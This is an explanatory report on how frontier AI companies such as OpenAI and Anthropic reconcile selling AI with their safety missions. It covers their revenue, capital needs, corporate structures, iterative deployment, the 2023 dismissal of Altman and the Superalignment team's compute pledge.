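# How frontier AI developers justify their commercial strategy alongside their claims to pursue safety

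## What frontier AI companies promise and what they sell

A frontier developer trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI belong to this group or are spending heavily to join it. Most of their leaders have warned that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. All six also sell AI, and they have to sell much more of it to pay for their next models. Since OpenAI's founding in 2015, developers have developed a fairly stable set of arguments for selling AI while warning of its dangers.

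On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The cover page gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In the same document Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", where an existential risk is one of human extinction or permanent collapse, and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the worry. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Less than four weeks after the filing, investors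 paid a record $81.3 billion for the shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

The warning is weak evidence of either candour or hypocrisy. US securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, and a company whose chief executive quotes odds of extinction would be reckless to leave the subject out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who went through the filing closely, complains instead that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". A company's conduct when safety and sales conflict is better evidence, and how strongly they conflict depends on where its money comes from.

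### Who the companies are and how they earn

OpenAI and Anthropic make their money from their models. Each also has a stated purpose of making advanced AI turn out well for humanity, which this report calls its safety mission, and has written it into its charter, certificate of incorporation or policies. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 charter defines such intelligence as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the mission referred to paid work long before OpenAI had much to sell. Both companies are now public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

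Both sell chatbot subscriptions, contracts to businesses, and metered access for software developers, who build a model into their own products and pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic relies more on metered access. Usage-based sales brought in 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, and about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the preceding year. It sells no advertising. Its sales rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

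A company that charges by the token earns more from products that use more tokens. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little supervision, and every step uses tokens. In Morningstar's investor interview *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst said the company was growing partly because customers deploy more agents and those agents complete more steps, which raises customers' bills. Anthropic therefore earns more as its customers delegate longer tasks to agents.

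OpenAI began as a consumer business built around ChatGPT, but it too is moving toward business customers. They supplied more than half of its revenue for the first time in the third quarter of 2026 (Blake, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, 2026). OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT. Annualised revenue from these ads reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). Annualised revenue multiplies recent sales up to twelve months, so holiday shopping inflates the figure. Even so, advertising is only about 6% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion.

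OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, well below Anthropic's, partly because the two companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

The other four developers have a parent company or an older business behind them:

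- Google DeepMind, whose stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, belongs to Alphabet. Its Gemini models feed Google's search engine, office software and cloud service, and advertising pays most of the bills.
- Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in 2025 to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone.
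- Microsoft sells AI inside its office software and through its cloud, and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, calls the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays in people's service.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded to "understand the universe", is part of the rocket company SpaceX. It sells subscriptions to its chatbot Grok.

These companies compete with one another but also do business together. Google owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude through its cloud and is one of Anthropic's two largest suppliers of computing power. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, Anthropic rents capacity in two groups of data centres from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. Some of the money invested in Anthropic, the developer with the most elaborate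 safety commitments, therefore goes to SpaceX, which owns a competitor.

Some missions also commit a company to more than others do. Meta and xAI promised access and discovery more than safety, so it is harder to find a contradiction between their missions and their businesses. This difference doesn't indicate whether their models are safer.

### Why they need outside capital

A developer pays for chips, electricity and training before a model has any customers, and it often reserves the chips and electricity years ahead. It then has only a short time to sell the model, because rivals release something better or cheaper within months. By then the developer's next training run, usually a larger one, is under way. Price competition further reduces what the developer earns. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models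 and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026.

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so by its own adjusted measure it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Investors cover the difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May.

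Anthropic needs capital more to pay for what it has promised to buy than to cover losses. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic signs such contracts partly because renting computing power at short notice is expensive. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss largely on $5 billion of such rentals.

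Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitments, Franzen observed, while its infrastructure contracts can require payment even for capacity it never uses. One equipment lease costs $125.2 billion over five years, or about $2.1 billion a month. If Anthropic held back a new model for three months of extra testing, it would lose sales of that model while still paying for the equipment. Its older models would earn something on the same machines, offsetting part of the lease payments, but Anthropic would still have a financial reason to release the new model sooner.

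To raise this much capital, a company also has to persuade investors that its revenue will become very large. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If investors one day value it at 25 times its yearly profit, a generous multiple for a mature company, OpenAI would have to make $50 billion of profit a year for the new investors to break even. That is about as much as its entire present sales. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need to sell $200 billion a year, four times the current pace.

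Frontier AI companies also need their sales to keep growing. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft can pay for much of their model training with profits from older businesses, so they can wait longer for AI to pay for itself. But their shareholders also expect a return, and Alphabet and Meta have borrowed heavily to build data centres.

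### Replacing work and assisting it

A company's total addressable market is the yearly revenue it would have if it captured all of the market it says it could serve. Businesses spend far more on wages than on software, so wages are an obvious source of revenue for a developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. How much the developer can charge employers depends on whether its product assists workers or does their work in their place.

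To use invented but plausible figures, a customer-support clerk might cost an employer $48,000 a year and answer 12,000 requests, or $4 a request. In one arrangement, an AI model looks up the customer's order and drafts a reply, which the clerk corrects and sends. This is augmentation, in which AI makes a worker more productive while the worker keeps doing the job. The employer might pay $30 a month for it, or $360 a year. In another arrangement, an AI agent reads the complaint, checks the order, issues the refund and closes the case. This is labour-replacing automation, in which AI does a paid task from start to finish, so the buyer needs less human work for it. If the seller charges $1 per request and the agent settles all 12,000, the employer saves three quarters of the cost and the seller collects $12,000, about 33 times as much as in the first arrangement.

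The distinction concerns tasks and does not always carry over to jobs. If AI-drafted replies let each clerk answer 30% more requests, an employer with ten clerks and a fixed number of customers can manage with eight. If agents make support so cheap that customers ask for much more of it, the employer may keep all ten for the difficult cases. A company can therefore truthfully call its product an assistant even if the product reduces employment. The same model, billed the same way, can serve both purposes, and the buyer often decides which.

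The companies are clearly trying to sell AI that automates work, though. The Straits Times credited OpenAI's recovery in 2026 partly to its focus on agents that "help customers automate work". Anthropic told investors that it wants Claude to take open-ended assignments, work alone for long periods and eventually run as millions of copies at once.

### Six justifications and three questions

In an essay of September 2026, NPR reported, Amodei described Anthropic's course as "a middle way". Refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, Amodei argued, and building it too fast would be reckless. Several separate arguments sit inside that position. Across the industry there are six main ones:

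- Revenue pays for safety research, which needs access to the strongest and most expensive models.
- Release teaches about risk, because the public finds uses and failures that a laboratory would miss.
- A careful competitor changes the others, by setting standards that rivals have to match.
- A seat at the frontier brings influence on policy, since governments listen to the companies that build the technology.
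- The benefits, such as new medicines and faster growth, are too large to withhold.
- The legal structure protects the mission when investors want something else.

The claims about competitors and policy are counterfactual arguments that defend what a company does by comparing it with what would happen if the company did not exist or held back. Such arguments are equally hard to refute and to confirm, because nobody can observe the world without Anthropic in it. Three questions help assess all six justifications, and the claim about safety research is a convenient example to apply them to.

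The argument that commercial revenue supports safety holds only if some of that revenue funds safety work that would not otherwise happen. That work must also reduce the danger by more than the company adds to it by building stronger models and pushing its rivals to move faster. Defenders of the argument usually say more about the research than about the pressure on rivals.

Evidence for that would include the share of staff and computing power that goes to safety research, and safety methods that other developers have adopted. A large total safety budget is weak evidence, since a company that multiplies its spending on everything will also spend more on safety.

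Much of what looks like a commitment to safety would also make sense for a company that cared only about profit. No business will give an agent access to its accounts if the agent sometimes invents figures or deletes files, so a purely commercial developer would also pay for plenty of research into reliable behaviour. Conduct that reduces profit is better evidence of a commitment to safety. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt the bottom line, and that investors would then have reason to press the company. A long and expensive delay would therefore be stronger evidence than the promise, though not conclusive, because a reputation for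 caution is itself worth money to a company whose largest customers are businesses with a lot to lose.

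## Taking investment and releasing products in the name of safety, 2015–2024

OpenAI had nothing to sell when it introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, argued that people with no financial obligations could concentrate better on doing good. They planned to publish their research and share any patents, and their backers committed $1 billion. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a later protest against OpenAI's restructuring, attributes to the founders the stronger view that the public would suffer if a company with proprietary profit motives developed artificial general intelligence (AGI).

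Openness was the other safeguard. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes OpenAI as wanting AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", and the press release reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) has the same words. The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely", though this is little evidence of anyone's motives. The original wording put a limit on openness, and OpenAI came to rely on that limit when it stopped giving its strongest models away.

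### A charter that measures intelligence by paid work

In 2015 OpenAI's founders wrote that AI could, at the extreme, reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI instead defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most paid work. A program that only helped accountants work faster would not qualify, so the definition describes automation that replaces human labour across most of the economy.

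The definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a threshold of capability. It doesn't show that the company planned at the time to sell replacements for workers. The charter requires OpenAI to use any influence it has over AGI to benefit everyone and to avoid concentrating power, but it has no mechanism for paying or protecting people whose work the machines would do better. The definition also allowed OpenAI to count progress in automating paid work as progress toward its mission, so the company did not need a new purpose when it later began selling AI agents to employers.

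In the charter, OpenAI also makes an unusual promise for a competitor, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because two careful laboratories racing each other may both cut their testing short to win, and neither has to if the one behind joins the one ahead.

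OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival depends on somebody deciding that the rival has good values, is careful and has a better-than-even chance of success. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so in practice OpenAI judges all three, and a company that is losing a race has reasons to doubt each of them. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is an early form of the argument that a developer must be at the frontier to have influence. The two commitments are compatible, since OpenAI could lead until a trustworthy rival overtook it. But staying ahead takes money continuously, while the promise to stop applies only if OpenAI declares that its conditions have been met. The principles that Altman published in 2026 leave the promise out, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites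 Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*.

### Why the nonprofit took investors

OpenAI never received most of the $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, with at least another $100 million in computing credits and discounts from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. By 2019 it had concluded that the most advanced AI would need ever more computing power, and it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, some 73 times the cash it had raised. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment", as TechCrunch reported in March 2019. OpenAI also had to compete for researchers with Google, which could pay them partly in shares. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to offer.

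OpenAI (2019) responded with what it called a capped-profit company. The nonprofit created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, and moved most of the staff into it. Investors and employees with stakes in the partnership could collect profits up to a fixed multiple, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees also signed agreements that put the charter ahead of their returns.

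The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If it earned $400 million, or 40 times the investment, the investor would keep all of it.

Some critics thought such a company was "limited" in name only, and TechCrunch suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have served just as well. OpenAI answered that AGI would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. On that assumption, the public would gain far more than they would. The first round raised just over $100 million, so its investors could claim up to 100 times that, or just over $10 billion. Two orders of magnitude more would be over $1 trillion.

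OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was better suited to distributing large profits than to encouraging caution. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI also described the cap as a safety measure, saying it removed the company's incentive to seize value "without bound" and release something catastrophic along the way. But until investors reach the cap, they gain from every dollar of profit, just as they would in an ordinary start-up, so the pressure to release a product early starts long before anyone has made a hundredfold return.

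OpenAI tightened the profit caps for a while. It negotiated the later caps with each investor separately, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online note about the scheme. It later loosened them. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years. OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, and its *Our structure* now describes every holder as having ordinary shares.

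OpenAI also gave its investors an unusual warning. In the operating agreement of its for-profit arm, quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It added that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. These terms had some legal force, since an investor who had accepted them would struggle to complain if the board gave up revenue for the sake of safety. But they may not have deterred many investors, because venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail, and a warning that the product might make money obsolete also implies that the returns could be very large.

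Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that this did not contradict OpenAI's founding philosophy, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its work. He said licensing would pay for the effort to build AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission. Microsoft's licences would also end once OpenAI's board declared that AGI had arrived. The board could therefore withhold a technology or end the licences, but doing either would have upset the partner that paid for OpenAI's computers.

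### Selling access to GPT-3

When OpenAI created the capped-profit company, it said it would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Fifteen months later, in June 2020, it began selling access to GPT-3, a large language model, through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation, but the customer did not receive the model itself.

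OpenAI (2020) gave several reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model. Revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Powerful systems would be hard to deploy safely, so OpenAI wanted to see what went wrong when customers used them. GPT-3 was too large and expensive for most organisations to run, so selling access by the request would let small businesses use it. OpenAI could also cut off anyone who used it for spam, harassment or disinformation, which it could not do if anyone could copy the model.

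OpenAI also used the argument about misuse to answer a charge of inconsistency. In 2019 it had at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, GPT-3's weaker predecessor, for fear of misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. OpenAI replied that the API gave it controls that publishing the model did not. It started with a private trial, reviewed each application before launch, and asked how open-ended the application was and who would use it.

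These precautions did make selling access safer than giving the model away. But they don't explain why OpenAI had to release GPT-3 at all, since a model kept in the laboratory is even easier to control. The case for releasing it rests on the money and on what OpenAI would learn. Keeping the model on its own computers also suited OpenAI commercially, because customers have less reason to pay for access to a model they can download.

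In 2020 OpenAI presented sales as a way to cover the costs of its mission. It was franker in December 2024, when it explained that "to raise additional capital" it had needed to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI, and so it built its first product. Both explanations can be true, but they create different pressures. A laboratory that sells products to attract investors has to show growth before every new round, whereas one that sells them to cover its bills can stop once the bills are covered. By September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

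The argument that developers learn about safety by releasing products has better evidence. OpenAI has written that real-world safety turned out quite different from what it had expected in the laboratory. It trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions more reliably and produced less toxic text, partly on requests that customers had typed into the API. OpenAI could hardly have invented such a varied set of requests itself. InstructGPT therefore shows that release can produce useful safety knowledge. It does not show that OpenAI released GPT-3 to get that knowledge, because the same training made the model much easier to sell.

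### Iterative deployment

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a few months it was selling one of the best-known products in the world. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote for the company in February 2023, turned the reasons OpenAI had given in 2020 into a general policy of iterative deployment, in which the company releases successively stronger systems so that it and society can learn about the risks by using them.

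Altman justified releasing AI systems gradually on the grounds that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so developers can't plan for AGI without "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". If they keep their systems secret until they have built something extremely powerful, he argued, they get only one chance to make it safe. Releasing weaker systems first would expose mistakes while they do less harm. It would also give governments time to regulate, workers and firms time to adapt, and the public a chance to decide what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low".

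Learning from use works well for failures that people can see and repair. If a chatbot invents legal cases or helps someone write a scam, users notice, and the developer can change the model. It works less well for the danger that worried OpenAI most. Five months after Altman's post, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that existing methods of controlling AI depend on human supervision and would not scale to systems much smarter than people. A weak model's good behavior under supervision may therefore be poor evidence of how a model too strong for people to supervise would behave. Learning from use could still help, for instance by showing when supervision begins to fail, but the developer would then have to stop and solve the problem before going further.

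Altman wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. The dangers he named were empowering malicious actors, causing social and economic disruption, and "accelerating an unsafe race". He gave no measure for any of them and named nobody outside OpenAI who would decide. He did support independent audits before release, public standards for halting a training run and, at some point, an agreement among the leading developers to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models.

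In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander, who often writes about AI risk on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI's post to a hypothetical statement by ExxonMobil. In it, the oil company consults the best environmentalists and promises to do everything they ask once climate change "starts to be a real threat", which means carrying on with business until then. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI was already testing its models and limiting their use. Still, a promise to be careful later only works if the company is willing to recognise when that time has come, and by then it will have more customers and larger debts.

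### Building early, before the chips pile up

Altman had a more technical argument for building AGI soon. The post distinguished how soon AGI arrives from how quickly much stronger systems follow, a transition AI researchers call takeoff. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination, partly because starting early would leave "less of a compute overhang", a stock of computing power that exists before anyone knows how to make full use of it.

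Suppose that developers train a new generation of models every year, each with twice the computing power of the last, and that chip factories can just keep up. The public gets to use each generation before the next arrives. If the developers stopped for five years while the supply of chips kept doubling every year, the first to resume could train a model with 32 times the computing power of anything the public had seen. Nobody would have used the generations in between or found their faults. On this argument, a pause may lead to a sudden jump later, and a laboratory that pushes ahead today may make the eventual transition smoother.

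In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz set out a fuller version of this argument. They thought it plausible that the overhang was smaller then than it would be later, and they argued that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves. They also listed ways the argument could fail. For example, even if slow takeoff were safer and more likely with early AGI, waiting could still be the better choice if it brought larger safety gains of another kind, perhaps from ten more years of research on controlling AI.

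The argument also depends on chips being scarce. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion to build chip factories because he expected a shortage of AI chips. Fortune (2024) calculated that the upper figure was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023, and described a plan in which OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build the factories together. Altman never raised anything like that sum for factories, but in October 2025 he said that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure, according to NBC News' *A nonprofit on top, billions below*.

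If a growing stock of chips makes a sudden jump more likely, adding trillions of dollars' worth of chips seems to work against the goal of preventing one. Hadshar and Lintz had named a sudden increase in the money available for computing as one possible cause of a jump.

The best defense of OpenAI is that an overhang is unused capacity. When new chips go straight into training and running today's models, developers immediately see what the extra computing power does, so each increase produces a slightly stronger system instead of a hidden reserve. Chip factories also take years to build, and a steady rise in supply to meet existing demand could make progress smoother than shortages that end abruptly. If other companies were going to build the chips anyway, OpenAI's involvement would change little.

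That reply supports part of the argument, but developers can still redirect chips that are already in use. A data centre that answers ChatGPT requests one day can help train a new model the next, or run a very large number of copies of it. If someone discovers a much better training method, AI capabilities will jump further if there are more data centres, even if those data centres were already busy. Altman's argument gave developers a reason to move early while chips were scarce, and the chip plan would have ended that scarcity. OpenAI's conduct fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that it wanted to build AGI soon and needed more chips to do it.

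### Google DeepMind gives up waiting

Iterative deployment can be gradual only if other developers also release their products gradually. Google provides the clearest evidence of ChatGPT's effect on a competitor, since it had its own chatbots before ChatGPT and had been slow to release them.

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by its co-founder Demis Hassabis, in 2014. DeepMind was known for research on games and science. Its best-known achievement was AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and it gave the predictions to scientists for free. In September 2022 DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow safety rules and support its answers with evidence, but did not release Sparrow to the public. In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis told Time, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," and compared some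 people in the field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material".

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". By December Google DeepMind had produced Gemini, a family of models for Google's products. Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that, given the choice, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold.

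Google's earlier patience had commercial as well as principled motives. The company earned its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that gave wrong answers, or gave right answers without showing any adverts, threatened that business. Google could wait as long as nobody else released one. The episode shows that caution at a rich company lasted until a competitor made it expensive. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told The Verge in February 2023 that people should know "we made them dance", meaning Google.

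That same month, Altman's post listed an unsafe race among the developments that could change OpenAI's plans. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was describing the competition as an achievement. It said that "vibrant competition" was partly the result of its own progress, pointed to safety work elsewhere, and wrote that its pursuit of leadership could inspire other organisations to advance the mission. OpenAI may be right that ChatGPT drew researchers and governments to AI safety. But it had warned of a competitive race in its charter, and it had done more than any other company to start this one.

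### The board dismisses Altman and takes him back

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, using the most important power that the capped-profit structure had given it. The board announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Brockman resigned the same day.

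The board did not legally need anyone's permission to fire Altman, but OpenAI could not operate without employees and computers. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In the letter, the employees complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That statement was defensible under the charter, because OpenAI's first duty was to humanity. Investors had also accepted in writing that they might lose all the money they put in.

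Reuters reported that the directors also approached Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, about running OpenAI and merging the two companies. Amodei declined. This was the closest OpenAI has come to joining a safety-conscious rival, though the board seems to have been trying to end a crisis more than to keep the charter's promise. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Sutskever and the other directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board, except for Adam D'Angelo.

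OpenAI's legal structure gave the board authority over the company, but it could not stop staff from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them after the board fired Sam Altman. The company's value lay in its people and in the computing power that Microsoft supplied, and the purple boxes in its employee and investor paperwork secured neither. An ordinary company might have faced the same revolt over a popular chief executive, but OpenAI had told the public that its nonprofit could override any for-profit interest. The first serious attempt to use that control failed in less than a week.

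The crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm's review found that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Outsiders cannot properly check that finding because the review produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's account of a 2026 New Yorker investigation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos, some by Sutskever and some by Amodei, that record "alleged deceptions and manipulations". Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the board, which was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit, had no say in one of OpenAI's most important releases.

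### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company warned that such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and gave itself four years to solve the problem. It also promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

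OpenAI's pledge of a share of its computing power to safety was the firmest evidence it had offered that commercial success would fund safety work. The share could be measured, and AI researchers inside a company compete for computing power. Altman's February post had called for safety to progress faster relative to capability, but had suggested no way to measure either.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, while its total supply was growing quickly. The pledge also left unclear whether the researchers would get that amount every year or spread over four years. If OpenAI had, for illustration, 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled that every year, it would have 1,500 units over the four years. Researchers who received 20 units each year would get 80, or about 5% of the total. If the 20 units were spread over the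 whole period, they would get little more than 1%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing someone familiar with the team's work, that the leadership never explained which reading applied. OpenAI could even have given the team 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the promised computing power in the fourth year.

Even so, half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised share. It drew on the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the person best able to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received about 1%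 to 2% of computing power, on the oldest hardware. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Its best defence is that work elsewhere in the company might have counted toward the 20%. The original announcement dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, which it described as OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", with other teams contributing. OpenAI has published no figures to show that such work was counted, and it would seem odd to give the computing power to other teams after calling this one the chief bet.

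In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". Leike had led the work and had little to gain by exaggerating. Kahn's sources all stayed anonymous, some because they feared losing their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements let it reclaim from former employees who criticised the company. Altman said that discovering this provision was "genuinely embarrassing", that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

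Altman and Brockman answered Leike with the argument for iterative deployment. They agreed that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, but emphasized testing the models in development, with "a very tight feedback loop", over theoretical work on controlling later ones. Such testing matters, but a company also needs to do it before it can sell a model. The Superalignment team was studying systems that OpenAI did not yet have, so its research did not support a product.

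OpenAI moved the remaining researchers, from a team of about 25, into other parts of its research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the argument that safety researchers do more good working alongside the people who build the models than apart from them, but thought the critics had reason to be sceptical. The argument depended on the researchers staying and continuing to work on the long-term problem. Fortune (2024) reported that several more had left by August 2024, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic.

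## Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier, 2021–2023

In 2019 some of Anthropic's future founders, then at OpenAI, worked out scaling laws, which describe how predictably a language model improves as its developer adds data and computing power. Their team then led the training of GPT-3, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). GPT-3 was the first model OpenAI sold. By early 2021 seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had left to start a competitor.

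In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the seven founders felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and did not deserve to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Fortune gives a slightly different reason, that the founders thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much.

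These complaints have different remedies. People who object to selling AI before it is safe might start an institute that sells nothing. Those who distrust the management might instead start a similar company and try to run it better. Anthropic became a similar company, though Amodei told Fortune that the founders had no idea at first how they would make money.

### The argument of "Core Views on AI Safety"

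Anthropic published the essay on 8 March 2023, when ChatGPT was three months old. The usual case for Anthropic's strategy has four premises:

1. Very powerful AI is probably coming soon, whatever Anthropic does.
2. Research on making it safe needs models at or near the frontier.
3. Those models cost so much that only a company with products to sell can pay for them.
4. A careful company among the leaders can influence its rivals and governments.

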